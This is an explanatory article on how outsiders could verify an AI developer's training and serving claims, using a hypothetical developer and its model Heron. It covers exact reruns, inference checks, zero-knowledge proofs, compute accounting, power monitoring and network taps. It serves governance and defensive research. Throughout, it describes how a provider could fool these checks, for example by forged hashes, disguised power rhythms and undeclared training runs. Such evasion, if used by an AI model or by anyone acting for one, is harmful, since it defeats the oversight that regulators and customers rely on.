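The extra running time depends heavily on the model and the chip. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. At the time, RepOps could use only one processor per run and only 32-bit numbers.

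Verde is a procedure for settling disputes. A customer gives the same training job to two companies. If their final hashes differ, each company sends a referee 100 hashes taken during training, and the referee finds the first one that differs. The companies then rerun only the stretch between that hash and the one before it, and send 100 hashes from within it. For a job of a million steps, three rounds are enough to find the first step where they disagree. The referee then finds the single operation that caused the disagreement and recomputes it, which takes about a hundredth of the computing that the model needs.

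The referee will always find the right answer if at least one company is honest, but if both report the same false result, there will be no dispute to settle. Verde also requires someone to repeat the whole job, and no one is likely to train Heron a second time just to check the first run. Verde could still help if an auditor reran one segment and got a different hash from Calder's, because a court or regulator could then find out who was wrong without having to trust either of them.

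In September 2026 Gensyn extended this method to a full pretraining run. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 processors for about a month. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and hashes for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer graphics card or an Apple laptop and get exactly the same bits. The replay program does the work of each of the 48 processors in turn and combines the results in the order the cluster used.

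This is the strongest evidence so far that exact recomputation can work for a real language model. It removes the tolerance, and with enough volunteers it could also remove the problem with sampling, because replaying every step would catch even a single poisoned one. The volunteers would need to coordinate, since 80,957 checks of randomly chosen steps would cover only about 63% of the run.

Training with Gensyn's software was about five times slower than with ordinary software, and closer to seven times slower with hashing included, because hashing the weights took 6 seconds of each 28-second step. Gensyn thinks it can eliminate almost all of the hashing time by hashing on the graphics processors. But its cluster's slow network held back the ordinary software more than Gensyn's, so the gap could be wider in a data centre with a faster network. If training were five times slower, Heron's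 50 days of pretraining would become 250. Gensyn also saved time by using 8-bit arithmetic, which left the model somewhat worse at predicting text than a 16-bit version trained the same way.

Gensyn calls RepOps proprietary, so anyone who uses it to check the run relies on Gensyn's software for the comparison. The method also needs public data. It can show that Open-1B learned only from the published text but, like AICert's certificates, it cannot show that the text has not been poisoned. Calder would have to let an auditor see Heron's data in private, and the public would then depend on the auditor.

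*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes an approach that takes less compute, in which a separate program runs alongside training and produces a record that outsiders can verify quickly. The checker relies on a few low-compute hashing steps being correct and doesn't have to trust the training program.

### Rerunning Heron's answers

Rerunning an answer from Heron is far easier than rerunning part of its training. It takes seconds on a few processors and needs no training data.

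To produce each token, Heron scores every possible next token, and a sampling program uses random numbers to pick one, so the same question can get different answers. If Calder reveals the seed used to generate those numbers, a checker with a copy of Heron can draw the same numbers and should make nearly the same choices. Calder has to fix the seed in advance, or it could try many seeds until it got an answer it liked.

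Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider and checker shared a seed. Rounding caused the remaining mismatches, and usually only two or three tokens could plausibly have appeared instead. The checker measures how much higher a different token scored in its own calculation, averages this over many tokens, and compares the result with the average for honest servers. It can do this faster than Heron wrote the answer because it already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together.

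After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the real model from one whose weights a provider had stored in 4 bits each to save money. With Llama 3.1 8B, it also detected smaller changes within a few thousand tokens, such as a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. That change was harder to detect in a larger Qwen model when the honest servers used two types of processor. The normal differences between the processors widened the range of results that the checker had to accept, so a dishonest provider could deviate further without being caught.

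Random checks work well against substitutions Calder might make to save money. If a cheaper model answers one request in ten, a checker who reruns 30 random answers has a 96% chance of including at least one from that model. A single answer may be too short to judge, but the checker can combine several. But if Calder altered answers for only one customer, who accounts for a millionth of its traffic, the checker would have to rerun about 3 million answers to have a 95% chance of including an altered one.

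Someone who has no seed can record part of the model's internal calculation instead. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less than small ones. Each record takes up 258 bytes, so an answer of 2,000 tokens needs about 16 kilobytes. In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion weights, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the checker used different processors.

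Karvonen and colleagues, however, report that TOPLOC's single tolerance for all models fails to catch smaller changes, such as storing the weights in fewer bits. They also point out that such a record shows only that the text and the internal values match. Calder could write an answer by hand, run it through Heron to produce the right values, and pass the check. A shared seed makes this much harder because it lets the checker also test how the tokens were chosen.

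But the checker then has to copy the sampling program exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running models. When only one token is left to choose from, some versions of the sampling process don't draw a random number. If the checker's program draws one anyway, its random numbers no longer match the server's. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers by guessing several tokens ahead, complicates this further.

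As with training, engineers can remove the tolerance by making the arithmetic exact. A server normally processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen model received the same request 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different answers. The company Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that gives the same result whatever else the server is handling. According to *Vosti* (2026), the makers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have since added similar modes, and so has the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Vosti* also formally proves, under stated assumptions, that a serving program always behaves this way.

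Researchers disagree about whether a rerun must match the original exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes by rerunning answers and checking that they are identical bit for bit. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats exact reproduction as infeasible. In its design, the provider commits to the scores it calculated for each token and proves cryptographically how far they are from those of the full model. Exact matching seems achievable for a company that controls its own servers and uses one type of chip. A checker comparing many providers with different equipment will probably have to allow for small differences for some time.

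### What Anthropic's prototype has found

Companies have their own reasons to want these checks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors.

Anthropic has since built its inference-verification prototype and begun signing its internal tokens, which had revealed one harmless fault by October 2026. Signing wouldn't have caught the earlier bug, because the machines would have signed the badly chosen tokens too. Rerunning the answers could have caught it if the checking software didn't have the same bug.

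Anthropic hasn't explained how the prototype links answers to weights. It may rerun a sample of the answers; Keri Warr, who helped develop DiFR, works at Anthropic. The company also hasn't published how much traffic the prototype covers, how often it raises false alarms, or whether anyone has tested it by secretly swapping the model. Without such a test, it's hard to know how many real attacks the prototype would miss.

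### Why the workshop favoured serving

More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the May 2026 workshop on verification. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, they paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, which seemed both possible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers want to know if an insider or intruder has tampered with a model, so they have a reason to build the tools even if no law requires it. An auditor could then use the same tools to check whether the model it tested is still the one in service.

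Several approaches could verify the work, including attestation, but recomputation has the advantage of not needing special chips. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University, another of the DiFR researchers, presented a prototype that accounts for the differences between honest runs. One remaining difficulty is that many large models send each token to a few of their internal "experts", and the choice of expert can depend on other customers' requests at the time.

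The participants treated checks on training, including how much computing a developer used, as future research. The programme of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* included the question of how partial reruns could give strong guarantees when results vary and the developer may be cheating. Open-1B, which came out four months later, partly answers this question for a small model with public data.

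Even for serving, the checker needs a copy of the model. Anyone can already test companies that serve open models such as Llama by turning off the randomness and comparing the answers with those from a trusted copy. Heron's customers can't do this because Calder keeps the weights secret, so they would need Calder to give an auditor access. The auditor would also need a complete and accurate record of Heron's prompts and answers. If Calder could leave the altered answers out, the auditor could rerun every answer in the record and find nothing wrong. Anjay Friedman of RAND, an American research organisation, led a discussion at the workshop on how to log this traffic securely and completely.

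## Can a developer prove how a model was trained without revealing it?

A checker who reruns part of Heron's training has to see the data and weights for that part. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. Calder would publish its commitments and a short proof, and anyone could confirm that the stated method turned the committed data into the committed weights, without seeing either. The checker would have to trust the mathematics and the software that carries it out, but not Calder, a chip maker or an auditor. Researchers have built such proofs for small models, but nobody has produced one for the pretraining of a model as large as Heron.

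### Checking a product without recomputing it

A proof is only useful if checking it takes much less work than the training did. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found that checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it.

Suppose Calder says that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Computing AB takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, because each of its 10^8 entries needs 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions. The checker instead picks a random vector r, a column of 10,000 numbers. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and then multiplies C by r. If AB = C, the last two results must agree. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes 2 × 10^8 operations, so the three multiplications take 6 × 10^8, about 3,300 times fewer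 than recomputing the product.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Calder claims that the product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last entry should be 50. With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23) and A(Br) is (63, 143), while Cr is (63, 145). The second numbers differ, so the checker rejects C. If both sides calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime p, the chance that a randomly chosen r misses the error is at most 1 in p, or about one in two billion for a prime near 2^31. Calder has to fix C before it learns r, since otherwise it could construct a wrong C that passes.

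Freivalds' check needs three additions before it can serve in a secret proof of training.

The checker in the example sees all three matrices. To keep them secret, Calder commits to them and proves a relation between the committed values. Most systems for large models do this with a method called sumcheck, which also relies on random challenges. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. At the end, Calder only has to open its commitments at a random point, and it adds random masking so that this reveals nothing about the weights. The challenges usually come from hashing everything Calder has sent so far, so Calder can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

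Heron also uses functions that aren't sums or products, such as exponentials. For these, the two sides agree on a table of every permitted input and its output, and Calder proves that each pair it used is in the table. A function of one 16-bit number needs a table of 65,536 rows.

Rounding is the hardest problem because it makes even faithful reruns differ. A(Br) and Cr round in different places, so Freivalds' check can reject a correctly computed C. Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, whose sums and products need no rounding. Calder would then be proving something about an approximation of Heron's training.

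### From one product to a whole training run

Calder begins by committing to its data and starting weights. In *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023), an early system for deep learning, the commitment also covers the labels, which are the correct answers used in training.

Next, Calder writes a training step as equations. These must cover the model's predictions, the backward calculation of how each weight contributed to the error, and the adjustment of the weights, including every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues cite about 2.9 terabytes of memory, roughly 200 times the size of the model. The computation fits on one processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

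Calder then proves that its secret values satisfy all the equations. This shows that the committed starting weights and the first batch of data produce a new set of weights, to which Calder also commits. The second step must start from those committed weights, the third from the next set, and so on.

A million separate proofs would be awkward to check, so each new proof can also show that the previous one was valid. The last proof then covers the whole run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen that works this way. Calder wouldn't need to decide in advance how many steps to run. At the end, the checker would have commitments to the data and the final weights, plus a proof that takes milliseconds or seconds to check.

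### Linking the stages of a pipeline

Training is only one stage of an AI pipeline. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) sets out six stages that would each need a proof. Balan is at the University of Surrey, and Learney and Wood work at Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre.

| Stage | What Calder would prove | What the team found in 2025 |
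|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The files are authentic, for example because a camera signed each photograph | Workable for signed images and simple edits |
| Extraction and analysis | Calder's filters and conversions turned the files into the training set | Proofs of isolated operations, such as filtering and sorting |
| Training | The stated method and data produced the weights | Workable for small networks |
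| Evaluation | The model with those weights earned the stated score | Workable for small models on public tests |
| Inference | The committed weights produced a given answer | Workable for models such as GPT-2 |
| Unlearning | Calder removed a person's data and its influence | Early systems, with no proof that users get the corrected model |

The second stage has the largest gap. Companies often use AI to filter their data, and Calder would need a proof of inference for every document the filter processed. If each proof took one second, 1,000 processors would need almost four months for a collection the size of Olmo's, which has 9.7 billion documents.

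Even if Calder had a workable proof for every stage, it would have to link the proofs. A proof of training shows that a certain model exists, and a proof of inference shows that some model produced an answer, but a customer needs to know that the two models are the same. The two proofs often use different systems, which convert the weights to whole numbers in different ways, so Heron ends up with two commitments that don't match. Calder would need a third proof that both commitments represent the same weights, and Balan and colleagues aren't sure that this would be efficient. A single proof of the whole pipeline would be worse, since Calder would have to prove the training again for every answer.

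They recommend that each stage check the previous stage's commitments and produce new ones for the next. A system called ZKAudit already links training to inference this way. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first proves that its committed data produced its committed weights, and an auditor can later request any calculation on the data or the weights. Balan and colleagues report that such audits cost from $108, for a copyright check, to $8,456.

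In most of these systems the equations reveal the model's architecture, which companies regard as a trade secret. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue a certificate, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

Researchers writing in 2025 knew of no full pipeline with proofs at every stage, and that still seems to be true. In their November 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues list systems for inference, training and audits, but none covers the whole pipeline. One of the closest, VFT, combines the proofs for every step of a fine-tuning run into a single certificate.

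### What the proofs cost

The time needed to prove a training update varies widely between systems. Balan and colleagues report that zkDL took less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took about 15 minutes per update on VGG-11, an image-recognition network. The difference is probably partly because zkDL ran on graphics processors and Kaizen also has to check its own earlier proofs.

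For language models, the best measurements are for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues tested a system called VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving one training step took between 38 and 253 seconds, depending on the length of the text, or 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running the step. Pretraining would be harder to prove because every weight changes. Even if the proof took only 5,000 times as long as the training, proving Heron's 50 days of pretraining would take the same 1,000 processors 685 years.

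Proofs of inference are much closer to being practical. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a 13-billion-weight model's pass through 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkGPT took 21.8 seconds to prove one pass through GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Two systems from 2026, DeepProve and zkAgent, need about a third of a second per token for GPT-2. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second on one processor for Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights. That is about 16 times as fast as zkAgent, with a model 250 times as large. Attestable's prover works directly on 8-bit whole numbers, which may explain some of its speed. If others can match that speed, Calder could feasibly prove a good share of Heron's answers.

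Xia and colleagues list Attestable's figure but didn't test it. They did test DeepProve, and measured 57 tokens per minute where its developers had reported 64 in the same setting. They also found a serious flaw in the public version of zkLLM they used. The code didn't tie the weights to the claim, so they could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

They also describe an attack that works even when the software is correct. A provider can choose weights so that a nominally large model does only the work of a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the committed model did produce the answer. Customers who know only that Heron has 30 billion weights could be fooled. They would be safer if they could match the commitment to the one in Heron's test report, because the model they were served would then have had to pass the tests.

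Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by proving the trained model's test scores instead. Calder commits to Heron's weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and Calder proves how well the committed model scores on them. The proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, although the prototype covered only the main operations. At that speed, 1,000 test questions would take about 36 hours on one processor. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it supports the test claim and doesn't show which data Calder used. Calder also sees the questions, so the auditor would need new ones for the next model.

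### A proposal for the largest models

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove how a frontier model was pretrained. They accept that existing methods are far too slow, but attribute this to how people have built them. Under their plan, Calder would prove only a random sample of Heron's training, and the proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that the processors actually performed.

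Before training, Calder publishes a hash that fixes the data, the starting weights and a specification of the method. The specification stays secret, so the architecture does too. Calder must also make its processors' results exactly repeatable. At every training step, the processors hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and Calder publishes these hashes in a chain. A device on the network cables, ideally owned by the checker, hashes the data passing between machines. Without this device, Calder could make up a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

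The checker commits to a secret random seed before training starts and reveals it only after signing the end of Calder's chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers Calder has to prove. Calder reruns those parts on its own processors and feeds the intermediate values to a proof program. The program confirms that the values match the published hashes, recomputes the selected numbers using the processor's rounding rules, and produces a proof that reveals none of the values.

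Because Freivalds' check fails on rounded numbers, the program recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20.

Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, assuming a training budget of $100 million. Training would cost 2% to 10% more, mainly because repeatable arithmetic is slower. The proofs would cost about $326,000 for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers and 10 checks of complete steps.

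### What the team measured and what it calculated

Most of these figures are calculations. The team measured the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic, using a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight processors. It ranged from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192. They also tested hashing and networking separately, but they haven't built the whole system. Their estimate for the proofs assumes a proving speed they admit may be optimistic. Their estimate that hashing adds 0.5% to 1.5% assumes better software than the version they describe, which adds 1.6% to 3.3%.

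The word "possible" in the title is premature. Training depends on a backward calculation that works out how much each weight contributed to the model's errors, and the team knows of no zero-knowledge proof of this calculation in ordinary rounded arithmetic for a model with even a million weights. They call producing one their highest-risk milestone and say that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. It is one of 13 open problems they list, though they still expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. Xia and colleagues cite the paper as *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, which suggests that the team has since chosen a more cautious title.

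The plan also doesn't yet cover a lot of current practice, including reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, and models that send each token to a few internal "experts".

Because the plan relies on sampling, it would probably miss a single altered step, as random reruns would. By the team's figures, proving a larger sample of 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget, and the $326,000 covers only 10 steps.

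Hardware faults make the results harder to interpret. Peigné and colleagues cite a rate of one silent error for every 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. Heron's pretraining took 1.2 million processor-hours, so Calder could expect between 12 and 120 errors even if it was honest. If it was dishonest, it could try to pass off tampering as a fault.

The plan looks much better for enforcing a limit on computing power. If Calder trained on twice as much data as it declared, half its steps would use undeclared documents, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. Extra training steps would show up in the network device's count of exchanges between machines. The team thinks $15,000 to $25,000 of proofs would be enough for this purpose. But the device monitors only the cluster it's attached to, so it wouldn't detect a training run in another building.

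Other researchers have so far treated the paper as a research agenda. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a rival design that would examine the evidence on isolated computers, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature. Paul Wang, one of the three researchers behind the June paper, is also cautious in his Manifund funding request, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*. He writes that the most likely failure is finding only secure methods that cost too much, or affordable ones that are open to attack.

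### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if all these problems were solved and Calder proved every step of Heron's training, the proof would show that the committed method and data turned the committed starting weights into Heron, but not where those weights came from. Calder could secretly train a model on pirated novels for a month, commit to the result as its "starting weights", and honestly prove everything after that. Peigné and colleagues list a check on the origin of the starting weights as a later upgrade. Requiring Calder to generate the starting weights from a public random number would probably close this gap.

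The proof doesn't show that Calder had a right to the data either, and mislabelled novels would pass, as they do with signed records. Calder could prove something about the contents, for instance that a public classifier flags fewer than one document in 1,000 as dangerous virology. That would be better evidence than a label, but the classifier makes mistakes, and Calder could run the documents through it beforehand and reword any that it flagged.

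Some of the data may also depend on facts that no calculation can establish. During later training, Calder might pay people to rate Heron's answers. It can prove that it used a list of ratings, but not that anyone gave them. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study computations that depend on answers from outside sources, such as human judges, physical experiments or the web. They prove, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such computations, even if both sides have far more time than the computation took. An efficient method does exist if the source signs each answer. Calder's raters could therefore sign their ratings, but a signature wouldn't show that a rater had read the answer carefully.

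The proof also doesn't show that the data was harmless. A saboteur could have poisoned some of the documents before Calder committed to them, and the proof would still be valid. Hardware certificates and exact reruns have the same limitation.

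## How would anyone know that nothing was left out of the record?

Hashes, attestations, reruns and proofs can all support a claim about a training run that Calder has declared, but none of them would reveal a run that Calder never mentioned. An example is the run that produced the second Heron, the model in another building that refuses no requests.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses two terms from arms control. Correctness means that the chips an inspector knows about are doing what their owner declared, and completeness means that the inspector knows about all the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. Finding one undeclared run would refute Calder's completeness claim, but to confirm it, Calder would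 have to show what all its chips were doing and that it has no others.

### Adding up the computing

For known chips, most proposals rely on bookkeeping. The checker counts the chips, estimates how much computing they could have done, subtracts the company's declared and verified computing, and asks about the rest. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would use it to show that a company has not trained a model above some size limit. If the verified workloads add up to the full capacity of the data centres, no capacity is left for a forbidden training run.

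Suppose Calder now has a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40% of their maximum speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Calder declares 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which leaves a gap of about 6 × 10^25. Some policy proposals apply special rules to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the gap is six times that. The missing operations would be enough to pretrain Heron about 35 times on the same kind of chip.

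Calder may still be honest, because the 40% is an estimate. Each percentage point of use equals 7.8 × 10^24 operations, so an error of 1.3 points is enough to hide a run at the threshold or to suggest one that never happened. The gap would be 10^26 operations if the chips averaged 45%, and zero if they averaged 32%.

Repairs and serving are also ordinary causes, and together they could explain almost the whole gap. If 5% of the chips were out of order at any time, the data centre did 1.6 × 10^25 fewer operations than the checker assumed. Chips that serve a model often calculate less than chips that train one, because they spend more time fetching the weights from memory and have quiet hours. If a fifth of Calder's chips served customers at 10% use instead of 40%, that would remove another 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

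The declared figure is uncertain too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. If Calder's declaration left out repeats equal to a quarter of the declared work, they would also explain the gap. The checker has to check that the estimate of chip use and the declaration either both count repeats or both leave them out.

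One option that Baker and colleagues describe is to assume that the declared work ran efficiently. The checker divides the declared operations by the most that a chip could plausibly have done in an hour, which gives the chip-hours that the declared work accounts for. Calder's chips were available for 216 million chip-hours. If the checker assumes 40% utilization, the declared work accounts for 174 million of them, or 80%. If the checker assumes 50% to be safe, the work accounts for only 64%. The higher assumption makes it hard for Calder to pass off a secret run as inefficiency, but an honest company with slow software would seem to have about a third of its chips unaccounted for. That company would need better evidence, such as detailed logs that a checker can test by recomputation.

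Even a good account of computing use would miss the second Heron. Pretraining it would take about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, or 0.6% of the data centre's total for those 90 days, and nobody is likely to estimate chip use that precisely. Further training to remove the refusals from the existing Heron would take far fewer operations. Computing accounts can therefore set an upper limit on the size of an undeclared run, which is useful for a treaty about very large models, but they can't show that nothing was left out.

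### Why training by reward looks like serving

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a grading program scores them. Writing the answers can take much of the computing, and it is the same kind of work as answering customers. If Calder's records show that 30,000 chips spent a month generating text with Heron, the text may have gone to customers, or to a grading program as part of training Heron's successor.

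To limit this, a checker would need a fairly complete account of the developer's computation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets the threshold at more than 95%, which would leave a developer less than 5% for secretly generating such answers. Calder's declaration covers 80%. The checker also has to establish where the declared answers went, for instance by comparing a sample of them with customers' records.

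### Shavit's chip logs

Most of the later designs build on the scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, detailed enough to prove how the run produced its weights. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large stock without inspectors knowing.

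Here the inspector starts with a chip, rather than an account, and checks what the chip did, so an undeclared run would leave fingerprints that Calder can't explain. If a country had a million logged chips and someone used 1,000 of them for a secret run, inspecting 3,000 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. The log stays on the chip, so inspectors can check it after the run has ended.

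But the inspector has to trust the chip's built-in software, and the scheme doesn't cover chips sold before the software existed or types of chip that the rules exempt. It also needs a reliable way to prove that a transcript produced a set of weights. Shavit adapted proof-of-learning for this, so the scheme shares that method's vulnerability to forgery.

### Measuring power from outside

A checker who doesn't trust the chips can measure how much power a data centre draws by putting their own clamp around its supply cable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time, but so do climate simulations and financial models, so total power draw is not enough to tell them apart.

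Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for a rhythm in power use instead. Chips that train a model together pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a link slows down. A simple test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of training runs when there was no drift, but only 23% after moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time.

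They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. Only one worked well, and even its most successful version was detected in 87% of day-long runs. In a small experiment, it also increased the computing needed for training by 93%, which few operators would accept for a 13% chance of going undetected for the first day.

The team simulated all the power data, because companies don't publish measurements from whole data centres, and devised its own model of serving. Power use in a real data centre could look different. Kimpson and colleagues also concede that some honest work, including serving in large batches, has a similar pattern of power use, and that the total energy used limits the amount of computation only weakly. The method targets ordinary synchronised training, so it would probably miss the part of reinforcement learning in which the model writes answers. Readings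 from a meter like this could justify an inspection, but they couldn't supply what is missing from Calder's account.

### Recording the traffic

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, aims for much more detailed evidence. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a state and all its companies collude to deceive a rival state, and the rival wants to steal their secrets. Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the amount of computing used for training, would be enough, because most rules states might want concern which model runs and what it does.

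The operator puts its servers behind a guarded perimeter that only monitored cables cross. On each cable, a simple device called a network tap copies the traffic and hashes it in blocks. Only the hashes leave the building. A glass splitter sends them to both the operator and the checker, and the operator recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the checker's device isn't sending out anything else. The operator keeps the traffic, along with a list of what each stretch contains.

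Later, the checker picks some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data into at least three sets of isolated computers inside its own data centre, including one that the operator trusts, one that the checker trusts and one from a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the recorded work and looks for violations. The sets release a short verdict only if they agree.

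The two sides don't have to trust each other's chips, but they do have to trust the splitters, which they can examine under a microscope, and the guards and sensors that prevent anyone from bypassing the taps. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a similar tap and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

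The taps help show that the record is complete because the operator has to explain everything that leaves the perimeter. If Calder trained a secret model on monitored servers, it would have to get the weights or the model's answers out, and the hashes would commit Calder to whatever crossed the cable. Sampling also works well, because 3,000 random checks that find nothing wrong give the checker 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is. If the checker samples records in proportion to the computing they cover, 0.1% of Calder's computing over the 90 days is about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of what Heron's pretraining took.

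That ceiling applies only to work that left a record. To show that the servers did nothing else, the checker must also account for their capacity. Cankaya suggests one useful test, filling a machine's memory with random data and then demanding pieces of it at short notice. A machine that answers in time has no room for a hidden model. But the draft's section on resource accounting is only a few sentences long and refers to forthcoming work by others. Cankaya also leaves out how to install the equipment securely, and describes the defences against leaks through radio signals and power cables as an open engineering problem.

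### Objections to the low-trust design

Cankaya argues that random checks should deter states because a cheating state has to escape detection every time, and a single detection would expose it. Readers objected that this works only if an alarm reliably indicates cheating. The design relies partly on AI inspectors, which will sometimes be wrong, to judge whether recorded work broke the rules. If false alarms are common, the checker may start to ignore alarms, including real ones.

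Cankaya addresses this objection in the draft, acknowledging that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and warning that treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system first to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that end in a verdict. One reader complained in the online discussion of the draft that this doesn't answer the objection, because the rate of false alarms limits what any procedure can achieve.

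Suppose the checker makes 3,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 raises a false alarm. That is about 110 false alarms a year. If the other state cheats once that year, the investigators have to find the one real case among about 111 alarms, and each investigation exposes some of the operator's secrets. They could probably manage this if most alarms had a simple technical explanation, but nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on a working system.

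Another reader asked whether the design would require a ban on training across several data centres, since traffic between them might go to computers that nobody monitors. Cankaya called this a tricky edge case and replied that future data centres will probably be large enough to make such training unnecessary. If not, the checker could treat each site separately, require the operator to explain all its traffic, and sample the links between sites at unpredictable times.

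Cankaya may be too optimistic in calling a training run split among sites an edge case. Parshall's calculations suggest that splitting a run usually adds little to the computing it needs, unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. Sampling the traffic between declared sites is a reasonable answer, though the volume would make it expensive. Cankaya recommends verifying serving first, and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

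### What the first trials will test

Companies have begun to build parts of these systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with the DiFR method of rerunning answers on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a trial with real opponents. Lucid is installing its equipment on two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. It wants to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them, and which model is loaded on them. It checks how the chips are used by comparing the institute's signed list of jobs with measurements of power and network traffic.

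The institute also runs the red team, which will try to defeat the system by faking power readings, forging attestations and tampering with the hardware. It writes the test plan, which Lucid can't review beforehand. Before testing, the two sides agree on how to publish the results, including negative findings. These terms matter because a company that designs and marks its own test can quietly drop the attacks that succeed. Lucid has allowed 18 months for the project, and its announcement describes the plan but reports no findings.

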